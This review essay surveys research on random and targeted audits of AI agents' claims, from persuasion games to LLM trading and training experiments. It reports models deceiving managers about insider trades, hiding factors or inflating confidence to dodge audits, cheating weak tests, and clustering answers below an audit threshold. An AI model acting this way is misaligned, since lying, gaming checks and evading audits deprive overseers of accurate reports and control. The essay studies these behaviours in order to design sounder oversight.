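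The audits were also always accurate, because the simulation tracked the true state of the desk. This makes the results easier to interpret, since mistaken checks can't explain the failed audits.

Bańka and Chudziak used one model and a fixed set of prompts, and they warn that another model or wording could lead a trader to comply less or look for loopholes. They didn't test a trader that explained itself in ordinary prose without typed claims. The silent trader gave no information, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the format from the benefit of giving any explanation. Testing a prose-only trader would require a different gating rule, because the current one rejects borderline proposals without typed claims, however good the prose is.

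### An earlier lying trader and later tests

An AI trader had already misstated its reasons in a 2023 experiment. In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, play an investment manager. The model received an insider tip about a merger, traded on it and left the tip out of its report to a fictional manager. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that the prompt did not tell the model to lie but did supply the role, the goal and the pressure to perform. Instructions that discouraged insider trading substantially changed how often the model made the trade.

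Scheurer and colleagues also varied the risk of being caught, so their experiment was an early test of deterrence on a language model. But the report was free text, with no typed claims that a validator could check against a record.

#### Changing the stated risk

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the scenario with seven openly available models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. In one condition, they used the prompt to warn the models that regulators were watching closely and would probably detect an insider trade. In another, they told the models that detection was unlikely and that similar trades had gone unpunished. Each condition had 2,800 runs with a single agent and 2,800 with a team of three, in which one agent gathered information, another proposed a strategy and the third decided and reported.

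| | High stated risk | Low stated risk |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single agents that made the insider trade | 22.1% | 45.4% |
| Of those, share that hid the reason | 89.3% | 88.2% |
| Teams that made the insider trade | 61.5% | 67.5% |
| Of those, share that hid the reason | 90.7% | 88.0% |

A single agent was half as likely to trade when the stated risk was high as when it was low, which is some evidence that an announced risk can deter a language model. Part of the gap may come from the low-risk prompt, because telling an agent that others got away with the same trade could encourage it however likely it thinks it is to be caught. The effect on teams was much smaller.

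Agents that did trade hid the reason about equally often in both conditions. This makes sense because the regulators in the prompt were looking for the trade, and an agent that had already made it had at least as much reason to hide it when they were watching closely. A random audit of the justification would put the agent at risk of being caught for the false report itself. Onyame and colleagues did not test that kind of threat, so their result is not evidence that auditing claims fails to deter false ones.

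They also compared two reasons for turning the tip down. In one condition, the agent first refused on ethical and legal grounds and then faced the same decision again. In the other, it first refused because it might be caught. Neither reason reliably prevented the trade, and the results were similar: 33.1 percent of single agents went on to make it after the ethical refusal and 35.0 percent after the one based on risk.

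The agent's general instructions had a larger effect than the stated risk. Onyame and colleagues counted the runs in which a single agent traded, hid the reason and kept up the deception when the manager asked directly. This happened in 7 percent of runs when the agent was instructed to act lawfully and avoid deception, and in 60 percent when it was instructed to pursue the goal even if that required deception. The share of single agents that made the trade also varied by model, from 15 percent for one DeepSeek model to 60 percent for one Gemma model.

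Training can lower these rates without any audits. Onyame and colleagues trained the models on examples of honesty unrelated to trading, then had a smaller honesty-trained model guide each model's answers word by word. Sustained deception by single agents fell from 31 to 6 percent of runs. Such training could explain an honest trader in Bańka and Chudziak's simulation, but their results don't show that it did.

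#### Separating motive from output

Shkolnikov argues that a false report is not enough to show that a model preferred to deceive. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so they sometimes give a false answer even when they assign the true one a higher probability. In a test with questions about a factual record, about one answer in five was false when the random choice could produce a false answer at all. Models often preferred the true answer in these cases. Some of the false claims an audit finds may arise this way, and a larger penalty would not prevent them.

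To get around this problem, Shkolnikov measured how strongly two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, favoured each answer before the random choice. In a version of the trading scenario, the manager asks whether the trader had non-public information. The models favoured a false answer more when the manager had no other source of information than when she already knew about the tip, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen.

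A manager who already knows the truth is in much the same position as a validator that checks every claim. The models' response therefore suggests that a check that is certain to happen can reduce false reports, at least under some conditions. But the effect depended heavily on the wording of the question. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was phrased positively, and only 8 and 1 when it was phrased negatively. Comparing a manager who knows the truth with one who doesn't also doesn't show how the models would respond to a 30 percent chance of a check.

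Shkolnikov also tested whether the models responded to the payoffs in their instructions. An instruction to maximise returns made them favour concealment more when hiding the tip protected the gains, as expected, but it also did so, less strongly, when hiding the tip would forfeit them. This result is tentative because the models had not reliably registered which answer would keep the gains. If it holds, changing the numbers for V and L in a trader's prompt may have little effect on whether it lies.

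Models also concealed much less when given a goal than when given an explicit tactic. In one condition, Shkolnikov told them to protect the position's gains and warned that naming a non-public source would reverse the trade. In another, the instructions also told them to present the trade as the result of public analysis, which raised the preference for concealment by about 48 percentage points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Bańka and Chudziak's high-temptation setting changed the trader's payoffs, which is closer to supplying a goal than a tactic. A tougher test of their protocol would give the trader a specific tactic for passing off a bad trade as a hedge and measure how often it succeeds with and without audits.

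## Experiments on which claims get checked

Bańka and Chudziak's risk manager picks claims to check at random. In their simulation, audits of a single claim never caught anything, so the results give little guidance on how a validator that can check only a few claims should choose them. The validator could instead check the claim that seems most important, or the one the proposer stresses most. Whether that works depends on what the proposer gains by making a claim and what it loses when the claim is checked.

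### One check, two claims

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, studied a listener who can check only one of a speaker's claims and a speaker who always wants the listener to say yes. In one example, a worker who faces no penalty for lying except rejection tells an employer about two previous jobs. The employer wants to hire only someone who did well in both, but has time to call only one former employer.

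Suppose the employer calls one of the worker's two references at random and hires the worker if that reference supports the claim. A worker who did well in both jobs is always hired, and one who did badly in both never is. A worker who did well in only one will claim to have done well in both and be hired half the time. The single call constrains the whole report to some extent, because the worker can't tell which job the employer will check.

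No rule can eliminate the remaining errors. Glazer and Rubinstein consider three workers: one who did well in both jobs, one who did well only in the first, and one who did well only in the second. They add up the chances that the employer decides wrongly about each. The total is at least 1 under any rule, because the two weaker workers can copy whatever the strongest one would say, and one call can expose only one of them. Taking the workers in that order, the sum is 0 + ½ + ½ if the employer chooses at random which job to call, 0 + 1 + 0 if it always calls the first job, and 1 + 0 + 0 if it rejects everyone.

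Choosing at random which claim to check reduces errors in some cases. Suppose a job applicant has had three previous jobs, the employer wants someone who did well in at least two, and all eight combinations of good and bad performance are equally likely. The employer can ask the applicant to name two jobs that went well, then check one of them at random. This leads to the wrong decision 19 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the best rule that doesn't use chance.

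In other cases, a fixed rule is better. Suppose a worker's performance in each of two jobs is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the employer wants a total of at least 1. If the employer calls a random reference to check the worker's claims, the decision is wrong a quarter of the time. If the employer instead asks the worker to name one job with a score of at least two-thirds and checks that one, the decision is wrong a sixth of the time. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that this kind of threshold rule is optimal when all combinations of scores are equally likely, a higher score always counts in the worker's favour, and averaging the scores of two unacceptable workers always gives an unacceptable result.

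Their results assume that checks are always accurate and that the employer knows how common each kind of worker is. With two claims, the employer doesn't need to commit to the best rule, because there is an equilibrium in which the employer follows that rule and would gain nothing by departing from it. Ball and Gao (2025) examine a similar game in *Checking Cheap Talk* and find equilibria in which the speaker's message reveals which qualities are highest and the listener checks one of those.

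#### When one check reveals everything

Carroll and Egorov consider a job candidate who wants to seem as skilled as possible overall, rather than to get a favorable yes-or-no decision. The firm can test either mathematics or coding. It asks the candidate to rate himself on both, then picks which one to test, with each skill's probability proportional to the level he claims. If the test contradicts his claim, the firm treats him as having no skill in either.

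Suppose a candidate's true skill levels are 0.6 in mathematics and 0.2 in coding. If he reports them truthfully, the firm credits him with 0.8. If he claims 0.6 in both, the firm is equally likely to test either skill. He gets a credit of 1.2 if it tests mathematics and nothing if it tests coding, for an average of 0.6. Raising his coding claim to 0.9 also gives an average of 0.6, because the higher chance of a coding test cancels out the larger credit. The candidate therefore does best by telling the truth, and the firm learns both skill levels from one test.

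This requires accurate tests, and the firm must know how the candidate values the impression he makes. Carroll and Egorov show that the firm can then learn everything if looking better at one skill is worth no more to a candidate who also looks good at the other, but not if it is always worth strictly more. For example, suppose only the weaker of the two skills counts. The firm would always have to test coding to stop a good mathematician who can't code from claiming both skills, and would always have to test mathematics to stop a good coder who is bad at mathematics from doing the same.

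The exchange–audit protocol resembles this last case, because a trade complies only if everything required of it is true. A trader with three true claims and one false one should get nothing. If rejection were the only sanction, a single check could not prevent every misreport, but adding a penalty can. If there are two claims and the risk manager always checks one at random, a trader with one false claim fails half the time, so misreporting stops being profitable once the penalty L is at least as large as V.

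#### People playing the checking game

In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) had people play Glazer and Rubinstein's game in a laboratory. The sender saw two numbers from 1 to 9 and made a claim about both. The receiver could look at one of the numbers and earned money by accepting when the total was at least 11 and rejecting otherwise. The sender earned money whenever the receiver accepted.

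In theory, the best a receiver can do is accept every sender with at least one number of 7 or more and reject the rest. This rule gives the wrong decision for 15 of the 81 combinations of numbers. In practice, senders usually exaggerated their weaker number, and receivers chose erratically which number to check, so they often missed the stronger one. Receivers earned less than the theoretical best.

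In a second version, senders chose which number to reveal. They usually showed the stronger one, and receivers' earnings did not differ significantly from the first version. Letting the sender choose does little harm in this game because a single high number is good evidence of a high total. But a trader with one false claim among several would offer a true one for checking.

### When the report decides what gets checked

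*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* examines what happens when a model can influence which parts of its report the verifier checks. The model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the question, called a factor, influenced its answer. The verifier replaces or removes one factor at a time and counts how often the answer changes. A factor's true influence is the probability that replacing or removing it changes the answer.

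In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts which of two job candidates is more likely to be hired. The candidates are a 28-year-old White man who arrives on time and a 35-year-old Black woman who has more experience but arrives five minutes late. The model chooses the man. Replacing "White man" with "Asian woman" doesn't change the answer, so identity has an influence of 0. Removing the job's requirement for punctuality changes it, so that factor has an influence of 1.

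For each audited factor, the model loses the square of the difference between the importance it reported and the influence the verifier measured. If the model reports x, the true influence is d, and the verifier runs n tests, the average loss is

(x − d)² + d(1 − d)/n.

The first term is zero if the report is true. The other term comes from measurement error and affects honest reports too. For example, if the true influence is 0.5 and there are three tests, the answer can change zero, one, two or three times. The measured influence is therefore never exactly 0.5, and an honest report loses 0.083 on average.

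If the verifier decides what to audit without looking at the report, measurement error doesn't affect the model's incentives, because the loss from that error is the same whatever the model reports. The model's best strategy is then to tell the truth about every factor that might be audited.

#### Why omission pays

If a verifier picks which factors to audit in proportion to the importance the model reports, the model can avoid an audit by reporting no importance for any of them. Suppose the verifier can audit one of two factors, each with a true influence of 0.5. A truthful model reports 0.5 for both, is audited, and loses 0.083 on average. If it reports 0 for both, the verifier picks neither and the model loses nothing.

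A verifier could avoid this problem by auditing a random factor whenever a report is blank, but a model would still benefit from omitting only some factors. Suppose one factor has an influence of 1 and the other 0.5. Tests of the first always give the same result, so an honest report on it incurs no loss. If the model reports 0 for the second, every audit goes to the first and the model has no loss at all.

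Carroll and Egorov's firm also tests in proportion to what the candidate claims, but the candidate tells the truth. He wants to look skilled, so he loses by leaving out a skill, and an accurate test never hurts him if he is honest. In contrast, the model gains nothing by admitting an influence, and each test leaves it slightly worse off on average even when its report is true. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat rule out such losses in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*. They consider a home exam in which students report their own scores and the examiner can recheck only some of them, and they require that an honest student never be penalised.

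#### Why a bonus leads to invention

The verifier could give the model a bonus for each reported factor it audits, but this encourages the model to make up influences. Suppose the bonus is 0.25 and a factor has no influence. If the model reports 0.3 for it and is audited, it receives the bonus minus a penalty of 0.09 (0.3 squared), for a net gain of 0.16. Reporting 0 would gain it nothing. In general, when audits follow the report, any invented importance below the square root of the bonus produces a net gain.

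#### Reserving some audits

The paper's solution is to reserve some of the audits for factors chosen without regard to the model's report. The verifier can still use the rest to check factors listed as important in the report.

In the example with two factors of influence 0.5, let s be the reserved share of the single audit. A truthful model still loses 0.083 on average. A silent model is now audited with probability s and, if audited, loses 0.333, of which 0.25 is for the false report and 0.083 is for measurement error. The truthful model loses less on average only if s × 0.333 is more than 0.083, so the reserved share must exceed 25 percent.

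More tests per factor reduce the measurement error, which lowers the share needed. If all factors have the same influence, the paper's formula gives the following minimum shares, regardless of the number of factors or audits.

| True influence of each factor | 1 test | 3 tests | 10 tests |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 80% | 57% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 4% | 1% |

Weak influences are the hardest to elicit, because hiding them makes a report only slightly false and measurements of them are relatively noisy. Irrelevant factors also raise the minimum share of audits that must be reserved. If three factors with no influence are added to the two with an influence of 0.5, the minimum share with three tests rises from 25 to 45 percent, because most of the reserved audits then fall on factors whose true influence is 0.

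These thresholds ensure only that the model does better by telling the truth than by saying nothing. In the example with influences of 1 and 0.5, a reserved share of 10 percent is enough for that, but the model would still gain by hiding the weaker factor. Preventing that takes a share of more than 18 percent.

### Tests on a simulated agent and on language models

The researchers first computed the most profitable reports for a simulated agent. They used influences measured in 4,000 cases, in which five language models each answered the same 800 questions on social bias, arithmetic, reading comprehension and general knowledge.

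| Audit rule | Reported truthfully | Hidden | Inflated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In proportion to reported importance | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
| The same, with a bonus for reporting | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
| Independent of the report | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The agent hid 36.9 percent of the factors, apparently all those that had any influence. The other 63.1 percent matches the share that the agent inflated once there was a bonus, which suggests that those factors had no influence and that 0 was the true report for them. If so, the verifier learned nothing from proportional auditing about what had driven the answers.

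With a reserved share of 10 percent, the agent reported truthfully in about 98 percent of cases. This share is below the 25 percent needed in the two-factor example, probably because the measured influences were far from 0.5. Hiding a factor with an influence of 1 lowers accuracy by one point. The agent lost 1.93 points per case by hiding about two factors, so most of them must have had an influence at or near 1. When the influences are exactly 0 or 1, there is no measurement error, and any reserved share makes telling the truth better for the agent than staying silent.

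This also weakens the result for proportional auditing. Without measurement error, an honest report loses nothing in an audit, so an agent does equally well by reporting an influence or hiding it. The paper's hiring example has no measurement error because all five factors have an influence of 0 or 1, so the model gains nothing by hiding any of them. Part of the 36.9 percent may therefore reflect how the program chose between equally good reports. The result still shows that proportional auditing gives an agent no reason to admit an influence, but it doesn't show how often an agent would gain by hiding one.

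The researchers found a similar pattern with two other scoring rules. Proportional auditing led the agent to hide 26 to 40 percent of factors, while a reserved share of 10 percent restored truthful reporting in 98.4 percent of cases under all three scoring rules. The audit rule therefore mattered more than the scoring rule.

#### Language models choosing a report

In the next test, the five language models, from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, chose from a menu that included a truthful report, one that hid every factor, one that inflated every factor, and several mixtures. When the menu showed each option's expected reward, the models nearly always hid every factor under proportional auditing and nearly always told the truth under report-independent auditing.

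The prompt told the models to pick the option with the highest reward shown, so this mainly tested whether they could find the largest number in a list. When the prompt described the audit rule without listing the rewards, the models responded to the rule much less, even though the description of proportional auditing stated that factors rated 0 are "essentially never audited". A sound audit rule may therefore fail to produce honest reports from a model that doesn't work out why honest reporting earns more reward.

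The researchers also ran repeated rounds in which each model saw its running score and the results of recent audits. Under proportional auditing, the models hid more factors and their reports were less accurate. The difference was clearer for the two strongest models, which played 20 rounds, and it appeared early. The researchers treat this as evidence of the direction of the effect and don't claim the models had settled on their best strategies.

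#### Mistakes without a motive

Models also gave inaccurate reports when they had no reason to. In one question, Helen did badly on a mathematics test at a job interview and John did well. When asked who was good at mathematics, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered John. Changing the candidates' genders or qualifications altered the answer, but the model rated the influence of both factors 0. It rated behaviour 1 and context 0.7, although changing either did not alter the answer.

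A verifier that followed this report would spend nearly all its audits on behaviour and context and never check gender. It would find that the model had overstated the first two influences but miss that it had omitted the third. Audits chosen independently of the report can find such omissions whether or not the model meant to mislead, which matters if honest errors are more common than deliberate deception.

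The measurements changed one factor at a time, so they miss cases in which two factors matter only in combination. Estimates for individual factors also varied with how the researchers worded the replacement. A trading desk can more easily check a claim against its list of holdings, but a recomputed risk figure can similarly vary with the choice of pricing model.

### How sparse audits make payments erratic

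A validator that ignores the report when choosing what to audit still has to decide how often to audit. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a system where six language-model agents each offer a piece of evidence and state how confident they are that it is relevant. The platform selects the two with the highest stated confidence, so an agent that wants to be selected has a reason to exaggerate its confidence.

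The researchers fixed each agent's evidence and initial confidence, then asked for its confidence again under different incentives. A reward for selection raised stated confidence by 0.22 on average compared with a neutral request. About 96 percent of the agents initially below the cutoff moved above it. Adding a score for accuracy reduced the average increase to 0.07, but 52 percent still crossed the cutoff.

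The accuracy score did not stop them because its penalty was the square of the exaggeration. Suppose being selected is worth 0.09 to an agent, and the score subtracts the squared difference between the agent's stated and true confidence. The agent then gains from any exaggeration of less than 0.3 that gets it selected. Similarly, a trader whose position would bring the desk to 101 against a limit of 100 needs only a small lie to win approval, so a penalty that shrinks with the size of the lie would not deter it. The protocol's fixed penalty L avoids this problem.

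Zhou and colleagues' solution cancels the reward for selection, charges each agent for the opportunity it takes from others, and pays it according to audit results. The platform sets the audit probability before it sees the reports and can audit any agent, including those it didn't select. To keep average payments the same at any audit rate, it divides each audited payment by the audit probability. At a 10 percent audit rate, an agent that would receive 1 per round under full auditing receives 10 in one round out of ten and nothing from audits in the others.

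An agent that maximizes only its average payoff has the same incentives under random audits as under full audits, but random audits make its payments much less predictable. At an audit rate of 10 percent, the variance of payments was 15 times as high as under full audits in a web-search task and 30 times as high in a task that involved diagnosing database faults. At that rate, the platform audited none of the six agents in about 53 percent of rounds.

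Zhou and colleagues calculated these variances by replaying audits on reports they had already collected, so they did not test whether language models report less honestly when audits are sparse. An agent that learns from its payments would need many more rounds to tell a good strategy from a lucky one. If it makes 20 proposals at an audit rate of 10 percent, it has a 12 percent chance of never being audited.

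When the agents had a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report, they exploited the plain accuracy score more, and 75 percent crossed the cutoff. Fewer than 1 percent did under the new scheme, and 2 percent did under a simpler scheme that only cancelled the reward for selection and added the accuracy score. As in the test with reward menus, better information about payoffs made a flawed rule worse and a sound rule more effective.

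Both schemes require the platform to know what selection is worth to an agent. When a simulated platform misjudged this value by 5 percent, it selected the right agents in the right order in 46.5 percent of rounds under the full scheme and about 15 percent under the simpler one, down from 100 percent. A trading desk would have the same problem if it tried to cancel out V exactly. A penalty well above the break-even level is safer.

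### Choosing which claims to check on a proposal

Unlike the factor reports, a trader's claims follow a fixed list, and the gating rule rejects a borderline trade if any claim on the list is missing. A validator should keep both features because they stop the trader from avoiding an audit by leaving out a claim.

A trader can fill in a whole form and still use one answer to avoid scrutiny, just as leaving it blank might. Suppose the form asks whether a hedge relies on shares held by another desk, and the risk manager investigates only when the answer is yes. A trader with a doubtful hedge will answer no. An honest trader may be tempted to do the same, because an investigation causes delay and risks a false alarm. The risk manager therefore has to investigate a sample of the no answers too.

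A risk manager can check some fields more often than others without basing its choice on the answers. Suppose a trader can win approval for a bad trade by lying about either intent or risk, and gains 2 from the first lie and 1 from the second. If the penalty is 4, audits must catch a third of false intent claims and a fifth of false risk claims to remove the incentive to lie. With one check per audit, a risk manager that divides its checks equally must audit 67 percent of proposals. If it checks intent in five of every eight audits, it needs to audit only 53 percent. Both plans are report-independent, because the risk manager sets the proportions before it sees the form.

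If only the intent field were checked, the trader would lie about risk instead. The trader looks for the field where a lie is most profitable after allowing for the chance of a check, so the form deters misreporting only as well as its weakest field does.

A risk manager may still want extra checks on claims that look suspicious, and the experiments give no reason to forbid them. The risk manager should add them to a fixed random share that covers every field and is large enough by itself to deter misreporting. A 10 percent share worked in the simulation, but it is not a safe default because the share needed depends on how noisy the checks are and how many fields could contain a useful lie.

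## Experiments that put random audits into training

Language models respond unpredictably to audit penalties that they only read about. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions said only that a regulation required certified suppliers, ten of the twelve models always chose a certified supplier. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 percent for Gemma 4 31B, while five models still complied every time. The fine only equalled the saving and an audit was unlikely, so breaking the rule saved money on average, and some models may simply have noticed this when they read the announcement.

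Telling a model that its work will certainly be checked may not help much either. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, so a model could pass every test only by cheating. Two models never cheated, and the other three cheated in 65 to 86 percent of runs. A note that a human auditor would review every file change had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple testing.

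Audits during training can change a model's behavior even if announcing penalties does not. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same request, a program scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. An answer's advantage is its score minus the average. If audits lower the scores of false answers often enough, the model produces fewer of them.

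Studies that have used random audits in training check answers the model has already given, so a failed audit only lowers the answer's score. In Bańka and Chudziak's protocol, by contrast, a failed audit stops a proposed trade before it is carried out.

### Why training needs an outside check

Developers often train models on automatic checks that a wrong answer can pass. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a developer cannot, in general, tell from the records of such a check which accepted answers are wrong. The records would look the same if all the accepted answers were right, so the developer needs information from outside the records.

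Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace a string of digits according to given rules. A simple check looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which those two were right and the rest wrong. After ordinary training, 99.4 percent of answers passed the check but only 2.2 percent were correct. They then audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and adjusted the training to make the errors they found less likely. The share of correct answers rose to 95.2 percent, compared with 97.2 percent when they audited every accepted answer.

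Auditing a quarter was probably enough because nearly all the errors came from the same trick, copying the hint. Catching one copied hint helps discourage the others. If a model had many unrelated ways to cheat, each would have to turn up in the audits before training could discourage it.

### Frequent mild fines against rare severe ones

Wang and colleagues tested whether it is better to audit often with a small penalty or rarely with a large one. They trained models with 1 to 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answer general requests. A reward model of similar size provided the lower-compute score, and the better score was the average from two reward models with 8 billion parameters each.

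The weaker reward model used in the audit experiments couldn't check facts and gave higher scores to confident detail. Wang and colleagues asked the trained models about things that don't exist, such as the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". Models trained on this score without audits made up an answer 97 to 100 percent of the time, up from 83 to 95 percent before training. In the combination of models that Wang and colleagues chose for the audits, 41 percent of the gain in the weaker reward model's score had no matching gain in the better reward model's score.

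An unaudited answer received the cheap score. An audited answer received

better score − F × max(0, excess − τ),

where the excess is the cheap score minus the better score, F is the fine per point, and τ is a tolerance that one answer in ten exceeded before this training. An audit here compares two scores, so it can penalise an answer for padding or formatting as well as for a false claim.

Wang and colleagues audited 2, 5 or 20 percent of answers and set the fine F at 50, 20 or 5 respectively, so the audit probability times the fine was always 1. In Becker's model of crime, all three settings should deter equally well. Because the audits fed the better score into training, that score was no longer a neutral measure of the results. The researchers therefore mainly measured how often two judge models from an unrelated family preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's on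 300 prompts.

| Answers audited | Fine per point | Win rate over starting model | Cheap-score gain not matched by the better score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |
| 100% | 0 | 75.7% | −26% |

The win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit probability, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.5. Rare severe audits did only slightly better than no audits. Nearly all of the improvement came as the audit probability rose from 2 to 5 percent, and raising it further to 20 percent added only half a point. However, the three runs at 5 percent differed noticeably, so it is uncertain where more audits stop helping.

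The 2 and 5 percent settings both halved the unmatched gain (last column), but only the 5 percent setting clearly improved the answers. A developer who measured only how much the model exploited the proxy score would have missed this difference.

#### What the control without fines shows

The three settings had equal expected fines but not quite equal penalties, because an audited answer also loses its excess. For an answer with an excess of 1.5 and a tolerance of 0.5, the average fine is 1 in all three settings. Losing the excess adds 0.03 to the average penalty when audits cover 2 percent of answers, 0.075 at 5 percent and 0.3 at 20 percent. With more audits, training also uses the better score more often, which could improve the answers even without deterrence.

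Wang and colleagues therefore ran a control in which audits replaced the weaker score with the better one but imposed no fine. With 5 percent of answers audited, the win rate was 1.4 points higher than with no audits. Adding the fine increased the gain to 4.3 points, so the fine accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement at that audit rate.

The experiment had no control at 20 percent, where replacing the scores should matter more, so some of the result there may not be due to fines. The comparison between 2 and 5 percent is better evidence that frequency matters, because the win rates differed by 3.7 points even though the average penalties were nearly the same.

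#### Why rare fines make training noisy

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the effect to noise. Their training method compared eight answers to the same prompt. Suppose all eight exceed the tolerance by half a point, but only one is audited. With F at 50, that answer is fined 25 points, and the other seven each get an advantage of about +3.6 because they score better by comparison. Training therefore pushes the model strongly away from one bad answer and towards seven that are just as bad. With F at 5, the fine is 2.5 points and the unwanted advantage is only about 0.36.

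These errors average out only over many groups of answers. When audits cover 2 percent of answers, 85 percent of groups contain no audit, compared with 17 percent when audits cover 20 percent. The lowest advantage Wang and colleagues recorded was −28.7 at the 2 percent rate, −7.5 at the 20 percent rate and −1.3 without audits. A few penalized answers therefore dominated the training updates when audits were rare.

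This reason for preferring frequent audits comes from the limited sample a model learns from, not from how an offender feels about risk. Each run generated about 307,000 answers, of which about 6,100 were audited at the 2 percent setting. Longer runs or larger groups might make rare fines work better, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

Two safeguards that needed no audits produced worse answers than using no safeguard. Penalising long answers lowered the win rate to 60.4 percent, and using the lower of two easily obtained scores lowered it to 61.4 percent.

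### Random or targeted audits

Wang and colleagues also tried auditing only suspicious answers. They compared the small reward model's score with one from a second small reward model, built on a different family of language models, and audited an answer when the first score was higher by more than a fixed margin. They set the margin to select 5 percent of the starting model's answers. As training went on, the two scores diverged, and they ended up auditing 8.2 percent.

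Targeted audits produced a win rate of 73.1 percent, compared with 70.9 percent for random audits at the 5 percent rate with the same fine. The difference could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two methods are equally efficient, because random audits added 0.28 points per thousand audits and targeted audits added 0.26.

That comparison probably favours random audits, because the first audits add the most. By the same measure, random audits at the 20 percent rate added only 0.08 points per thousand, and their win rate was lower than that of targeted audits even though they checked 2.4 times as many answers. A fairer test would run random audits at 8.2 percent. If the win rate followed the fitted trend, it would be about 71.7 percent, still slightly below that of targeted audits.

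#### Gathering below the threshold

A model can learn to avoid audits that follow a fixed targeting rule. Tax economists look for this kind of avoidance by checking whether unusually many people report incomes just below a threshold. Wang and colleagues applied the same test to the gap between the two scores. Under targeted audits, there were 3.7 percent more answers just below the margin than a smooth curve would predict. Under random audits, which have no margin, the excess was 0.1 percent.

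The evidence is tentative because the difference between the two figures is 3.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.2 to 7.6, which includes zero. The rule also audited more answers as training went on, so the model did not avoid audits on any large scale. A stronger model or a longer training run might lead to more avoidance.

#### When random audits failed

Targeted audits did far better in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models of 3 and 4 billion parameters on two coding tasks in which a model could pass a weak test by cheating, for example by writing its own version of the test. The models already cheated in about a quarter of their answers at the start of training, and the researchers could check only about a third of the passing answers against a reliable test.

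The larger model made 16 attempts at each problem in its task. Li and colleagues first audited the problems on which the fewest attempts had passed. Cheating fell almost to zero within about ten training steps in all three runs. When they audited the same share of passing answers at random, cheating rose to between 36 and 56 percent, not far from the 53 percent without audits. The targeted audits also needed about half as many checks, because there were fewer passing answers to check once cheating stopped.

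The order of the audits mattered because this training method gives a passing attempt a larger advantage when fewer of the 16 attempts at a problem pass. A successful cheat has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only attempt that passes, 1.7 if four pass, and 0.56 if twelve pass. Checking the problems with few passes first therefore removes the cheats that training would reinforce most.

A simpler explanation for the failure of random audits is that they were too infrequent to make cheating unprofitable. A passing answer scored 3.5, a failing one 0.5 and a detected cheat −2.5. Compared with failing honestly, a cheat gained 3 if it succeeded and lost 3 if an audit caught it, so audits had to catch half of all cheats for cheating to break even. The random audits covered only a third, and a cheat still earned about 1.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure. The result does not show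 that random audits would fail at a rate above break-even.

Larger penalties did not reliably make up for infrequent audits. Li and colleagues also tried a score of −11.5 for a detected cheat, which lowers the break-even audit rate to 20 percent, and audited 40 percent of passing answers at random. Cheating stayed below 2 percent in only one of four runs. The training method divides each advantage by the spread of scores in its group, so in a group of 16 no advantage can fall below −3.75, however large the penalty. Wang and colleagues' method had no such limit, but severe fines caused noise.

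The targeted method also failed when too few answers were audited. When Li and colleagues checked 10 percent of passing answers, cheating remained above 40 percent. Adding the larger penalty reduced cheating to 2 percent for a while, but it later rose to 45 percent. When they checked 20 percent of passing answers, the targeted method worked with the ordinary penalty.

The targeted method lost its advantage when a detected cheat received the same score as a failing answer. Cheating then spread to problems where most attempts passed, which the method rarely audited. The cheating rate ended at 46 percent, compared with 42 percent under random audits. Choosing a fixed share of audits at random would still have covered those problems.

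A validator cannot copy this targeting rule directly, because it usually sees one proposal rather than 16 attempts at the same problem. But in addition to the fixed share it audits at random, it can still run extra checks on the claims where an agent would gain the most by lying.

### Related models as judges

A validator built on the same language model as the proposer might be too lenient, or easier to fool. Wang and colleagues tested both possibilities with three model families (Qwen, Llama and OLMo). For each family, they trained a model to write answers and a reward model to judge them.

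Before any optimisation, the reward models overscored answers from a model in their own family by about 0.1 standard deviations more than reward models from other families did. If a validator approved half of all proposals and its scores followed a bell curve, a bonus of this size would raise approvals to about 54 percent. A desk could offset a constant bonus with a slightly stricter cutoff.

Wang and colleagues found no clear evidence that related judges are easier to exploit. They trained Qwen and Llama models against reward models from both families and compared them after they had moved equally far from their starting points. The unearned share of the score gain differed by 0.2 percentage points between related and unrelated pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 points in either direction, so a moderate difference is still possible.

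The amount of training data mattered more than the judge's family. In a test that picked the highest-scoring of 64 answers, 42 percent of the gain was unearned when the reward model was trained on 5,000 comparisons, compared with 17 percent when it was trained on 80,000.

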